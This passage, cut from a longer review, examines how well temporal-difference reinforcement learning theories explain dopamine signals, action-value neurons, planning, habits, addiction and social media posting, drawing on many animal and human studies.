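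They tracked the face and body movements of mice learning for the first time that a cue meant a reward. Mice with larger dopamine responses to the first rewards went on to prepare better for the reward, but they did not develop the stronger dopamine responses to the cue that the value account would suggest. Coddington points out in The Transmitter that dopamine neurons usually keep responding to rewards an animal has learned to expect, only less strongly. This fits a learning rate, which should only shrink, better than a prediction error, which should disappear. Dudman compares the shrinking learning rate to steering a boat, where large corrections help at first but later make the driver overshoot.

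The two theories are hard to separate because a learner multiplies its learning rate by its error, so the change doubles whichever one dopamine doubles. Researchers at Janelia found that large rewards prolong dopamine signals and speed up learning, according to Neuroscience News' *Large Rewards Accelerate Learning Speed by Extending Brain Signals*. The Rescorla–Wagner rule also gives faster learning with a larger reward, even with the same learning rate. If that rate is 0.5, a reward of 2 raises a cue's strength from 0 to 1 in one trial, while a reward of 1 raises it only to 0.5.

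Blocking separates the theories better. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons during a fully expected reward, the rats learned about the new cue. If the reward prediction error was zero and dopamine only multiplied it, the rats would have learned nothing about the cue. Policy learning can avoid this problem if dopamine multiplies some other quantity, such as how far the animal's behaviour was from the best preparation for the reward, but its supporters then need to show that the brain calculates that quantity.

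Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, tested whether dopamine tracks learning rate in rats that learned faster when the situation was less certain. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens did not differ with the rats' learning rate, but it did depend on how uncertain they were about when the reward would come. Another possible explanation for dopamine responses to expected rewards is therefore that the animal knows a reward is coming but not exactly when. By contrast, Dudman's group reported in 2026 that dopamine in foraging animals matched a learning rate shared across many options, and that changing the dopamine changed learning as predicted.

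Which theory fits better may depend partly on the task and the brain region. Paton thinks policy learning is the better explanation in some parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, while TD learning may still take place in the ventral tegmental area and the striatum. An actor–critic program combines policy learning with TD learning.

### Neurons that respond to more than reward

The 1997 theory treated dopamine neurons as broadcasting a single number, but even in the original recordings some neurons did not fit that pattern. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published recordings from dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. Some neurons responded to what the mouse saw, others to its movements, and others to how well it had been doing recently. Daw, who had expected a simple prediction-error model to fit, told The Transmitter that he had been "just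 so blinded."

Dopamine neurons that reach the tail of the striatum respond to threats rather than reward, and help mice learn to avoid danger. Erin Calipari's group at Vanderbilt University found that dopamine release follows foot shocks as well as rewards, and is greatest for new stimuli. Some dopamine neurons seem to signal errors in predicting actions. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine activity depends on whether it sings better or worse than expected, but when a male sings to a female, his dopamine activity depends on her call.

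Lee, Daw, Witten and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the maze results without giving up the TD error. No single dopamine neuron receives information from the whole brain, so each may calculate an error from only a few features of the situation. For example, one neuron might receive information about the mouse's position and another about pictures on the wall. Suppose a step lowers the value predicted from position by 0.1 and reveals a picture that raises the value predicted from pictures by 0.4. The first neuron fires slightly less and the second much more. Someone recording them separately would conclude that one responds to movement and the other to pictures. But their errors add up to 0.3, the same error a single neuron with all the information would signal.

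In this *feature-specific* model, all the neurons also learn about the reward, which explains why neurons that respond differently during the maze can respond alike when the water arrives. Dudman objects that the model reproduces the general pattern of the recordings but not the numbers. The model also does not easily explain neurons that respond to threats and ignore reward. Explaining those seems to require a separate error for danger.

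Some findings challenge the idea that dopamine is only about value. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine responses when one reward replaces another of equal value, a swap that should cause no error in predicted value. TD theorists can explain these responses by assuming that an animal learns several values at once, for example one for each kind of food. But dopamine also helps animals learn connections between events when there is no reward, and it affects how readily they later learn about a cue. Dudhabhate and Costa think these results need a different framework. One candidate keeps the prediction error but extends it to everything the animal predicts, including what it will see or taste next.

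### When does a flexible theory stop being testable?

Most of these replies keep the TD equation but change what the animal is assumed to know. Qian and colleagues added states between trials, Priestley and Akam added a map, and Lee and colleagues divided the situation among neurons. The equation cannot make predictions until someone specifies the states, and there are endless ways to do that. Jeong and colleagues therefore call TD theory "currently unfalsifiable" unless its supporters commit to particular states.

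Namboodiri thinks the theory is also judged by a standard that unfairly favours it. If one version succeeds, supporters credit the whole class of models, but if every known version fails, they can say that the right one has yet to be found. He adds that different versions explain different experiments, and that an animal cannot be using a different algorithm in each one. Paton replies that refuting one model does not refute the whole class. Gershman says he would drop the theory "on a dime" if the evidence were strong enough, but he does not think it is.

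Changing the states in a TD model is reasonable when the new states also predict something beyond the result they were meant to explain. Qian and colleagues' two states meet this standard fairly well, because they correspond to real features of the task and also predicted when mice would start licking again after odour B. The researchers also trained small neural networks, with at most 50 units, using only the odours, the rewards and the TD error. The networks developed internal states similar to the hand-designed ones, so the states need not be an arbitrary choice. However, the training method was not biologically realistic, and nobody has shown that mice learn their states this way.

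The repair becomes suspicious if every experiment needs a new set of states. The early-juice experiment of the 1990s was a mild case, since theorists had to change how the model represented time. ANCCR has this problem too. It has 12 adjustable settings, and Uchida complains that it needs untested assumptions to explain why dopamine dips when an expected reward is missing.

Some tests depend much less on the choice of states, and Uchida argues that critics should concentrate on these. The teleport experiment is a good example. If a mouse knows where it is and that food lies ahead, the TD error must jump briefly when the mouse suddenly moves closer. A lasting change would have been strong evidence against the theory. A similar test on the rival side is Burke's rule that animals learn ten times as much from each reward when rewards are ten times rarer. Choosing a new set of states does not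 by itself produce this effect.

So far, each side has done best in experiments of its own design. Qian and colleagues' networks would allow a fairer comparison, because they learn their own states. TD theorists could fix a network's design and learning rate using the odour experiments, then train it on tones and sugar at Burke's intervals without changing anything else. If the network needed about an hour and a half of training at every interval from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, that would support TD theory, because the training time could easily have varied with the interval.

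## Does the brain learn action values as Q-learning does?

Even if the temporal-difference (TD) theory of dopamine is entirely correct, the brain could be using an actor–critic, SARSA or Q-learning to choose actions. These methods assign different values to a situation that offers a choice, so they predict different dopamine bursts when the options appear.

### Three predictions for a bad choice

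Suppose a monkey sees two pictures. One always brings juice and the other brings it a quarter of the time, so they are worth 1 and 0.25. The monkey picks the better picture on 80% of trials. It cannot tell beforehand which pictures will appear, so the size of the dopamine burst should depend on the value it gives the pair.

| Method | Value of the pair | If the monkey will choose the better picture | If it will choose the worse picture |
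| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor–critic | Average over the monkey's usual choices | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Q-learning | Value of the better picture | 1 | 1 |
| SARSA | Value of the picture it will choose | 1 | 0.25 |

The critic in an actor–critic does not distinguish between actions, so it averages their values, weighted by how often each is chosen (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85). Only SARSA predicts a smaller dopamine burst before a bad choice. Researchers can therefore tell the methods apart only if the animal knows what the options are worth and still sometimes picks the worse one.

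### Monkeys and rats disagree

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons encode decisions for future action*, Morris, Nevet and colleagues (2006) studied monkeys that had learned four pictures, which brought a drink with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On most trials, a monkey saw one picture and responded to it. Occasionally it saw two and had to choose between them after a couple of seconds. The monkeys divided their choices between the pictures roughly in proportion to their chances of bringing a drink, so they sometimes took the worse one.

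When two pictures appeared, the dopamine burst nearly matched the burst produced when the chosen picture appeared alone. This match emerged within 200 milliseconds, long before the monkey could respond. In *Choice values*, Niv, Daw and Dayan (2006) concluded that SARSA was the most natural reading and called Q-learning's use of the maximum "too clever for the dopamine cells". The result also counts against the idea that the burst selects the action, because the firing seems to reflect a decision already made. Morris and colleagues thought other brain areas made the decision and passed it on to the dopamine neurons.

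The monkeys still sometimes chose the worse picture, which was another problem for the actor–critic, because an actor that keeps getting better results from one picture should eventually stop choosing the other. This behaviour is odd under SARSA too. A learner may try a poor option to find out more about it, but the pictures' values had stayed the same for weeks, so these monkeys had nothing left to find out. Niv and colleagues also pointed out that such well-trained animals were no longer learning anything, so the experiment could not show that these errors train choices.

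A year later, Matthew Roesch, Donna Calu and Geoffrey Schoenbaum reported the opposite result in rats. Their rats chose between two wells, one of which gave a larger or an earlier reward. One odour told the rat to go left, another told it to go right, and a third left the choice open. After the third odour, the dopamine neurons at first responded according to the better option, even when the rat then went to the other well. This fits Q-learning. (A reader who looks these experiments up in the 2009 review by Niv will find the two interpretations swapped.)

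The rat result is better evidence against SARSA than for Q-learning. If the wells are worth 1 and 0.25 and a rat takes the better one on 90% of trials, a critic would learn the average, 0.925, which is hard to distinguish in noisy recordings from Q-learning's value of 1. The burst may also have begun before some rats had decided, in which case it could not have reflected their choice.

Morita and Kato (2014), in *Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting*, noted that the rat recordings came from the ventral tegmental area and the monkey recordings from the substantia nigra, so the conflicting results could be reconciled if the two areas use different methods. But the species and tasks also differed. Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013), in *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity*, simulated all three methods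 on the rats' task and found that none fitted both the choices and the dopamine responses. When they fitted the models to the rats' behaviour, the simulated errors settled much faster than the real dopamine responses did.

In most later recordings, dopamine responses depended on the animal's choice, though not always as SARSA predicts. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, let monkeys choose between a familiar picture, which brought a large drink half the time, and a new one whose odds they had to learn. Dopamine bursts were larger when the monkey was about to choose the better picture, and the difference appeared about 130 milliseconds before its eyes moved. But when the monkey chose the familiar picture, the burst was also larger if the rejected picture was worse.

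The burst was smaller when the rejected picture was more valuable, which none of the three methods predicts. Under SARSA, the rejected picture should make no difference. Under Q-learning and the actor–critic, a better alternative should make the burst larger or leave it unchanged. The value of the chosen picture minus the value of the other fitted the average response best, although only 15 of the 99 neurons showed this pattern clearly individually.

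*Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) gave clearer support to SARSA. The researchers changed the rule that linked cues to correct responses, and at first the mice kept following the old rule. When a mouse responded correctly to a cue whose correct response had changed, it was therefore making a mistake under the rule it still followed. Dopamine at the cue was lower on these trials than on trials where the old response was still correct. SARSA predicts this because the action the mouse was about to take still had a low value. Q-learning would have used the value of the action the mouse believed to be best.

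On balance, the recordings favour a signal that depends on what the animal will do, which is evidence against Q-learning's maximum. Off-policy learning would still be useful to a brain, however. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, a modelling study, points out that the striatum does not fully control behaviour. If other areas often choose the action, on-policy values reflect their choices too, so they do not show how much reward the animal would get if the striatum chose every action. Off-policy learning would avoid this problem, and taking a maximum is only one way to do it.

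### Do striatal neurons store action values?

Another approach is to look for stored action values in the brain, most obviously in the striatum. SARSA and Q-learning both need a value for each action, while a basic actor–critic does not.

In *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum* (2005), Samejima, Ueda and colleagues trained two monkeys to turn a handle left or right for a large or small drink of water. Each direction's chance of earning a large drink stayed fixed for a block of 30 to 150 trials and then changed. In a "90-50" block, for example, a left turn had a 90% chance and a right turn had a 50% chance.

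The blocks separated the value of an action from the monkey's tendency to choose it. The value of turning left is much higher in a 90-50 block than in a 10-50 block. It is the same in 50-10 and 50-90 blocks, although the monkey prefers left in the former and right in the latter. A neuron that encodes the value of turning left should therefore fire differently between the first pair of blocks but not between the second.

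The researchers analysed the firing of 142 neurons in the second before the monkey moved. In 55 of them (39%), firing was related to the value of one action but not the other. In 43 of these, firing was not significantly related to the choice itself or to the speed of the movement. Researchers reported similar neurons in many later experiments, and the idea that the striatum represents action values became widely accepted.

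Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that none of this evidence was sound. Their first objection was that an action's value changes slowly as an animal learns, and a neuron's firing often drifts slowly for unrelated reasons, so the two will often appear related by chance. The usual statistical tests miss this because they treat every trial as independent, when a hundred trials of slow drift may provide only as much evidence as a few independent observations.

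They simulated neurons that really did encode action values, and the standard analysis identified 42% of them. They then simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, and the analysis identified 42% of those too. It even found "action-value neurons" in real recordings that had nothing to do with the task:

| Neurons compared with unrelated action values | Classified as action-value neurons |
| --- | --- |
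| Simulated random drift | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats doing another session's task | 43% |

Longer experiments do not solve the problem. With more trials, a weaker correlation with action value is enough to pass the standard test, so neurons whose firing rates drift pass at least as often.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test, which classes a neuron as an action-value neuron only if its firing matches the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions. When they applied it to earlier recordings from rats' basal ganglia, the share of neurons classed this way fell from 32% to 3.6%. In simulations, it also detected fewer of the genuine action-value neurons, 29% instead of 42%, but that loss seems too small to explain the drop.

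Their second objection would apply even without drift. In policy learning, an animal learns a tendency to go left or right without learning a value for either. When they simulated neurons that encoded only this tendency, the standard analysis still classified 38% as action-value neurons. The tendency to go left rises with the value of going left and falls with the value of going right. In noisy data, often only one of these two correlations is statistically significant, and researchers had then taken the other's lack of significance as proof that it did not exist.

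They could not retest Samejima and colleagues' neurons, because the data were not public. The 2005 result may be right, but the original analysis cannot establish it.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They argued that the comparison with other sessions can be too strict, because the better side in their rat experiments switched at the start of every block, so action values in different sessions often rose and fell together. Even so, signs of action values survived this test in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Using other tests that allow for drift, they found these signs in every area of the rat brain they examined except the dorsolateral striatum. In the monkey experiments, the values changed at random from trial to trial, so slow drift could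 not have produced the results.

This answers the first objection well but the second only partly. Most of the neurons related to an action value were also related to the sum of the two values or the difference between them. Depending on the area, between none and 23% were related to an action value alone. Each neuron seems to combine the two values in its own proportions. Other cells could recover each action's value from such a mixture, but the recordings do not show that they do, or that animals choose by comparing the recovered values.

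The most direct recent test used dopamine stimulation as the only reward. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) recorded 5,109 neurons while mice turned a wheel left or right to have their dopamine neurons stimulated. After allowing for drift, they found that 20% of neurons in the striatum tracked the value of an action, so dopamine activity is enough to produce such signals. The signals were weakest in the nucleus accumbens, the main target of the stimulated neurons, where TD theorists might have expected them to be strongest.

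But to find these neurons, the researchers first had to estimate the mice's action values from their choices. They used a version of Q-learning for convenience, though an actor–critic and a method that learns only a policy fitted the choices equally well. An experiment like this can show that dopamine changes striatal activity in a value-like way, but not which algorithm the mouse is using.

### Planning in the two-step task

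All three methods are model-free, meaning they rely on stored values instead of working out where an action will lead. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether people choose this way. In the *two-step task*, a person first picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The person then picks one of two symbols on that screen and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

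Trials with a rare transition help distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose someone picks A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen, and wins. A model-free learner credits A, because choosing A was followed by money. A model-based learner credits the blue screen, and knows that B is more likely to lead there. If pink is worth 0.4 and the win raises blue from 0.6 to 0.8, the value of A rises from 0.46 to 0.52, but the value of B rises more, from 0.54 to 0.68, so the model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B.

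| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual screen, win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Usual screen, no win | Less likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| Rare screen, win | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Rare screen, no win | Less likely to repeat A | Repeats A |

The 17 people in the study showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but much less so after a rare transition. A mixture of the two kinds of learning explained their choices better than either alone. The model-free part was a form of SARSA with eligibility traces, so even that part was not evidence for Q-learning.

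In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, reflected model-based predictions as well as the model-free prediction error that Daw and colleagues had expected. It reflected model-based predictions more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. The two kinds of learning may therefore be less separate in the brain than they are in the theory.

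Later work has made the model-free half of the result less certain. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. They also showed that a purely model-based learner who misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the positions of the symbols matter may seem to repeat whatever was rewarded. The opposite mistake is also possible. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that some model-free strategies can imitate planning once an animal has had enough practice. The task is good evidence that people can plan, but weaker evidence that they also keep a table of action values.

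### Learning without action values

Q-learning also fits people's choices in simpler tasks, where they are told immediately whether each response was right. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Anne Collins argued that this fit is misleading. Collins reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people who had learned which of three keys to press for each of several pictures. Some blocks had only two pictures and others as many as six, too many for most people to hold in mind.

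A value learner should avoid a key more strongly the more often it has failed. People did this when there were few pictures, but with many pictures they were much worse at avoiding old mistakes and tended to repeat them. Collins found that two processes explained the choices best. One is working memory, which learns an answer at once but holds only a few answers and soon loses them. The other is a slowly formed habit of repeating whatever key the person pressed before, whether or not it was right.

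Such a habit can still end up correct. If working memory leads someone to press the right key 60% of the time and each wrong key 20% of the time, the strengths of the three habits will approach 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The right key then has the strongest habit, even though rewards don't directly update habit strengths. Neither working memory nor habit is reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but together they produce behaviour that looks like it. Collins's task favoured working memory, because correct answers never changed within a block and feedback was always accurate. An animal that learns uncertain odds over several weeks may depend much more on values.

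In the same year, Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues reported a dopamine signal that could train such habits. Their mice learned to go to one side or the other depending on the pitch of a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved, and the rise behaved like an *action prediction error*:

error = action taken − action predicted

The first term is 1 if the mouse takes the action and 0 otherwise. Suppose a mouse goes left after a low sound, and its habit of doing so has a strength of 0.2. The error is then 0.8, and with a learning rate of 0.5, the habit's strength rises to 0.6. The next time the mouse goes left after that sound, the error is 0.4 and the strength rises to 0.8. Reward does not appear in the calculation. When the researchers manipulated this dopamine signal and the area that receives it, they found that the signal strengthened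 links between sounds and actions as the equation implies.

A learner with only this action error would make habits of whatever actions it happened to take first, as Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations confirmed. It needs a reward prediction error to steer it towards good actions at the start, and the action error can then make them stable. The finding therefore adds a second teaching signal without replacing the first. But it makes action values less necessary, since an actor–critic could guide early learning without them and habit could then maintain the learned actions.

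### Watkins's doubts

Watkins, who invented Q-learning, also has doubts. His lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning and Animal Learning*, list eight reasons to question whether reinforcement learning is an adequate account of animals. He recalls that the theory once looked so promising because an animal could start as a simple Q-learner, and evolution could then add improvements such as planning and better rewards.

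Several of them concern large state spaces. To meet the Markov condition, a shopper's state in a supermarket has to include which items are already in the basket. With ten items on the list, there are 1,024 possible baskets, so a learner that stores a separate value for each state needs 1,024 values for every spot in the shop. Neural networks can estimate values for states the learner has never visited, but Watkins considers this a weak way to discover anything. A value also leaves out most of what the animal has learned. In a lecture theatre with two exits, the value of a seat reflects only the route to the better door, so it doesn't help the animal find the other door if the better one is locked.

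Q-learning does not specify how to explore, and exploration matters even more in a large world. An animal visits only a tiny fraction of the possible states, so what it learns depends mainly on where it happens to go.

Much of what animals do is also *innate*. The slides link to a project that tracks migrating cuckoos. A young cuckoo is raised by foster parents of another species and then flies to Africa without its own parents to guide it, and it can hardly learn the route by trial and error. Evolution could have supplied a reward function and left the bird to learn the rest, but Watkins asks whether it is plausible for animals to inherit a reward function that would produce such behaviour. It might be simpler to inherit the behaviour itself.

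His most awkward examples are cases of *instinctual drift*, which Keller and Marian Breland described in 1961. The Brelands used food rewards to train animals for shows and advertisements. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. The pigs did so eagerly at first, but over the following weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air, as pigs do when they root for food. Raccoons that had learned to put coins in a box started rubbing them together instead of letting go.

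These habits delayed the food, and the animals got worse with practice, even when they were hungrier. Q-learning, SARSA and actor–critic methods should all learn to favour an action that brings a reward sooner over one that only postpones it. Assuming that rooting is rewarding in itself would save the theory, but adding a new reward for each strange behaviour could explain anything. Watkins leaves open whether such cases are exceptions or something fundamental.

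## Can reward learning explain addiction and compulsive behaviour?

The Brelands' pigs kept rooting with their coins even though it delayed their food. People also persist in things that seriously harm them, and many who take drugs say they want to stop. Theories of addiction based on reward learning attribute this to a fault in how the brain learns values. These theories grew out of the older idea that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical.

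### Self-stimulation

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current into parts of their brains. The current brought no food or water, so the obvious explanation was that it felt good, and Olds later wrote of "pleasure centres". Researchers also learned that such stimulation, like many addictive drugs, releases dopamine, and many concluded that dopamine produces the pleasure.

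But the pressing shows only that the current makes a rat press again. This fits Thorndike's definition of a satisfying state, which he had worded to avoid guesses about feelings. People can report their feelings, and in the early 1960s Robert Heath studied patients who could stimulate their own brains. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, the neuroscientist A. David Redish (2021) notes that the stimulation that most strongly drove behaviour was not always the most pleasant.

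### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Redish had proposed the best-known reward-learning model of addiction in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). Dopamine neurons stop responding to juice once a monkey expects it, but cocaine acts on dopamine chemically, so it should cause a surge however well the user expects the drug. Redish added this surge, D, to the temporal-difference (TD) error:

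δ = the larger of γ[r + V(next)] − V(now) + D, and D

Because of the second part, the error after a drug can never fall below D. In the example below, food and a drug each give a reward of 1, the drug adds a surge of 0.2, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

| Times received | Error with food | Value of food cue afterwards | Error with drug | Value of drug cue afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
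| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 10.75 |

At the fourth dose, the ordinary calculation gives 1 − 1.05 + 0.2 = 0.15, and the floor raises this to 0.2. Every later dose adds another 0.1 to the value of the cue. Without the floor, the surge would act like a slightly bigger reward, and the value would settle at 1.2. The model therefore depends on the claim that expectation cannot cancel the surge. Usypchuk and colleagues' blocking experiment gives this claim some support, since their rats kept learning from dopamine stimulation that they had good reason to expect.

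In Redish's own simulations the surge was only 0.025, so at a learning rate of 0.5 it would take 80 doses to raise the drug's value by 1. The simulated user takes the drug at first because it is rewarding, and compulsion develops slowly. The more often the user has taken the drug, the larger an alternative reward must be to tempt them away. A rise in price also reduces drug-taking less than it reduces the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish thought this might explain why paying people in vouchers to stay off cocaine helps but often isn't enough, and he predicted that vouchers would work best early on.

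He considered it "highly unlikely" that value really grows for ever. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, all values stayed finite and the simulations behaved in much the same way.

### Do drugs prevent blocking?

The model predicts two bursts of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue and one at the drug. Later recordings in rats showed both, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, whereas the model has only one dopamine signal.

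A more telling prediction is that cocaine should not produce Kamin's blocking effect. If a tone already predicts cocaine, the error is still D instead of zero, so an animal should also learn about an added light. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in rats in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that cocaine produced blocking, just as food does.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine raises dopamine by slowing its removal and makes dopamine neurons fire less, whereas nicotine increases their bursts. The researchers trained 134 rats with food or nicotine, then let them press a lever that turned on the second cue. The table gives that lever's average share of all presses, where 0.5 means no preference.

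| Reward | First cue did not predict the reward | First cue already predicted the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Blocking occurred with food but apparently not with nicotine. However, the nicotine rats in the first column had hardly learned about the second cue either, so there was little learning for blocking to prevent. The difference between the two rewards was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

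Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 74% of their presses on the lever for the second cue, compared with 50% among the lowest responders. Food-trained rats showed no such difference. Redish counts this as a success for the model in the animals most prone to overvalue the drug. This is a reasonable hypothesis, since most people and animals that try a drug don't become addicted, but seven rats are weak evidence for it.

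Another experiment contradicted the model more directly. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under Redish's model, even a small dose should add value to the remaining lever, but Redish acknowledges that the results did not fit this prediction.

### How much do rats value cocaine?

How strongly rats seem to prefer cocaine to other rewards depends on the test. In one common test, each dose requires more lever presses than the last, and rats will work harder for cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between the two, most took the sweet water. Redish thinks the two tests engage different decision systems, one that relies on stored habits and one that considers outcomes.

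A simpler explanation may be that cocaine is a stimulant, so a rat that has just had some may press more at anything. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) describes a version of the test with a ten-minute wait after each reward, long enough for the stimulant effect to wear off. Rats then worked no harder for cocaine than for sweet water, and the wait did not change how hard they worked for the water. Much of cocaine's apparent value in the original test therefore probably came from its direct effect on activity.

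A minority of rats choose cocaine over the alternative, and they also tend to be the ones that will cross an electrified floor to get it. Redish notes that nobody knows whether these rats fail to show blocking. Checking this would test his model much better than averaging over all animals.

### Revising the model

The floor in Redish's equation has another odd consequence. Suppose a dose comes with an immediate shock worth −5. The ordinary calculation gives a large negative error, but the floor replaces it with +0.2, so the user learns to value the drug even more. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) objects that punishment deters animals that have just started taking a drug, and loses its effect only after long use. Its model has several levels of decision-making, from abstract plans down to specific actions. Punishment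 can lower the value of the abstract plan early on, before repeated doses have built up a strong preference at the lower levels. The model also allows blocking with drugs.

Explaining relapse required a different change to the model. In ordinary TD learning, a cue that no longer leads to a reward loses its value, but people who have been off a drug for a long time can relapse quickly. In *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007), Redish and his co-workers proposed that a learner whose reward stops coming may conclude that it is in a new situation. It would then keep the old value and use it again when the old situation seems to have returned.

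They applied the same idea to gambling. Their simulated gambler raised the value of a bet after a win, but often classed a loss as belonging to a different situation. It could therefore keep losing without learning that gambling loses money. This explanation does not need D, which is absent from gambling because no drug is involved. The review *Disordered gambling* (2014) points out that the 2004 model seems to make drugs uniquely addictive, which is hard to reconcile with people who cannot stop betting.

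*Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) treats addiction as the result of many possible faults. One person might overvalue a drug because of a dopamine surge, another might take it out of habit, and a third might smoke in the mistaken belief that it impresses people. Redish gives the example of someone who robs a shop for drug money, which takes planning and can hardly be a well-practised habit. He now calls addiction a symptom rather than a disease.

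Explaining addiction by several possible faults is more believable than blaming a single cause, but it is also harder to refute, because a result that doesn't fit one fault can always be explained by another. The explanation becomes testable only if researchers can identify which fault a particular person has and show that the matching treatment works better. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) goes further, arguing that models built on TD errors may be fundamentally at odds with how people experience addiction.

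### Wanting and liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge offered a different account in 1993. They separated "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they maintain that dopamine drives wanting but not liking. They argue that drugs make the dopamine system over-reactive for a long time in some vulnerable people, so these people want the drug more and more without liking it any better.

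The main evidence comes from rats' facial expressions, which differ when they taste something pleasant and something disgusting. Berridge and Robinson found that changing dopamine altered how much rats pursued a reward but not their expressions of pleasure. Drugs that act on the brain's opioid receptors did change those expressions.

Facial expressions are an indirect sign of pleasure, but people's own reports agree with them. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), people said they wanted less food, cocaine or heroin after researchers blocked or lowered their dopamine, but they rated it just as pleasurable. The review regards these cases as exceptions. It argues that people normally want things for their reward value, and that wanting and reward value diverge mostly when a drug, an illness or an experimenter interferes with dopamine,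 which would still include addiction.

Like incentive salience theory, TD theory distinguishes dopamine from pleasure. Redish wrote in 2004 that the TD error is not pleasure, and that the learned value of a situation is closer to wanting than to liking. The two theories differ over how wanting grows. In Redish's model, the user learns a higher value for the drug with each dose. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), Zhang, Berridge and colleagues combine what an animal has learned about a cue with the present state of its brain. If a cue has a learned value of 1 and the brain's reactivity triples, the cue's pull could rise to 3 the next time the animal meets it, without another dose to learn from. This could explain why a craving can strike suddenly after a long time without the drug.

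### Likes as rewards

Many people compare social media to a Skinner box, a chamber in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner's rats pressed levers for food. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues tested this comparison in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), using more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on separate forums for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

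This model of social media posting is adapted from a model of how fast rats press a lever. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. The more likes a person has been getting per day, the more they miss by waiting, so the best gap between posts gets shorter. The model learns the rate of likes from experience, using a reward prediction error, and adjusts the gap.

The researchers compared the learning model with one in which each person has a fixed average gap between posts and ignores likes. The learning model described about 70% of the Instagram users better. These users posted about 18% sooner, or roughly eight hours, when their estimated rate of likes was high. On the forums, the gaps were 8 to 18% shorter.

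Likes and posting could rise together for other reasons, for instance when someone on holiday has better pictures to share. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes instead of 10 to 19. This is good evidence that likes can affect how often people post, at least over a short session.

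It isn't evidence of addiction. Someone who posts a little sooner after a popular picture may have no trouble stopping, and the researchers did not measure harm or loss of control. They also studied only posting, although people can spend hours scrolling without posting anything. Lindström and colleagues state that their data do not directly show whether heavy use is addictive, and that they cannot speak to what happens in the brain. The publicity was less careful. The University of Amsterdam's press release had the title *We post so much on social media because we learn from rewards*, and Earth.com covered the study under the headline *Why are so many people addicted to social media?*

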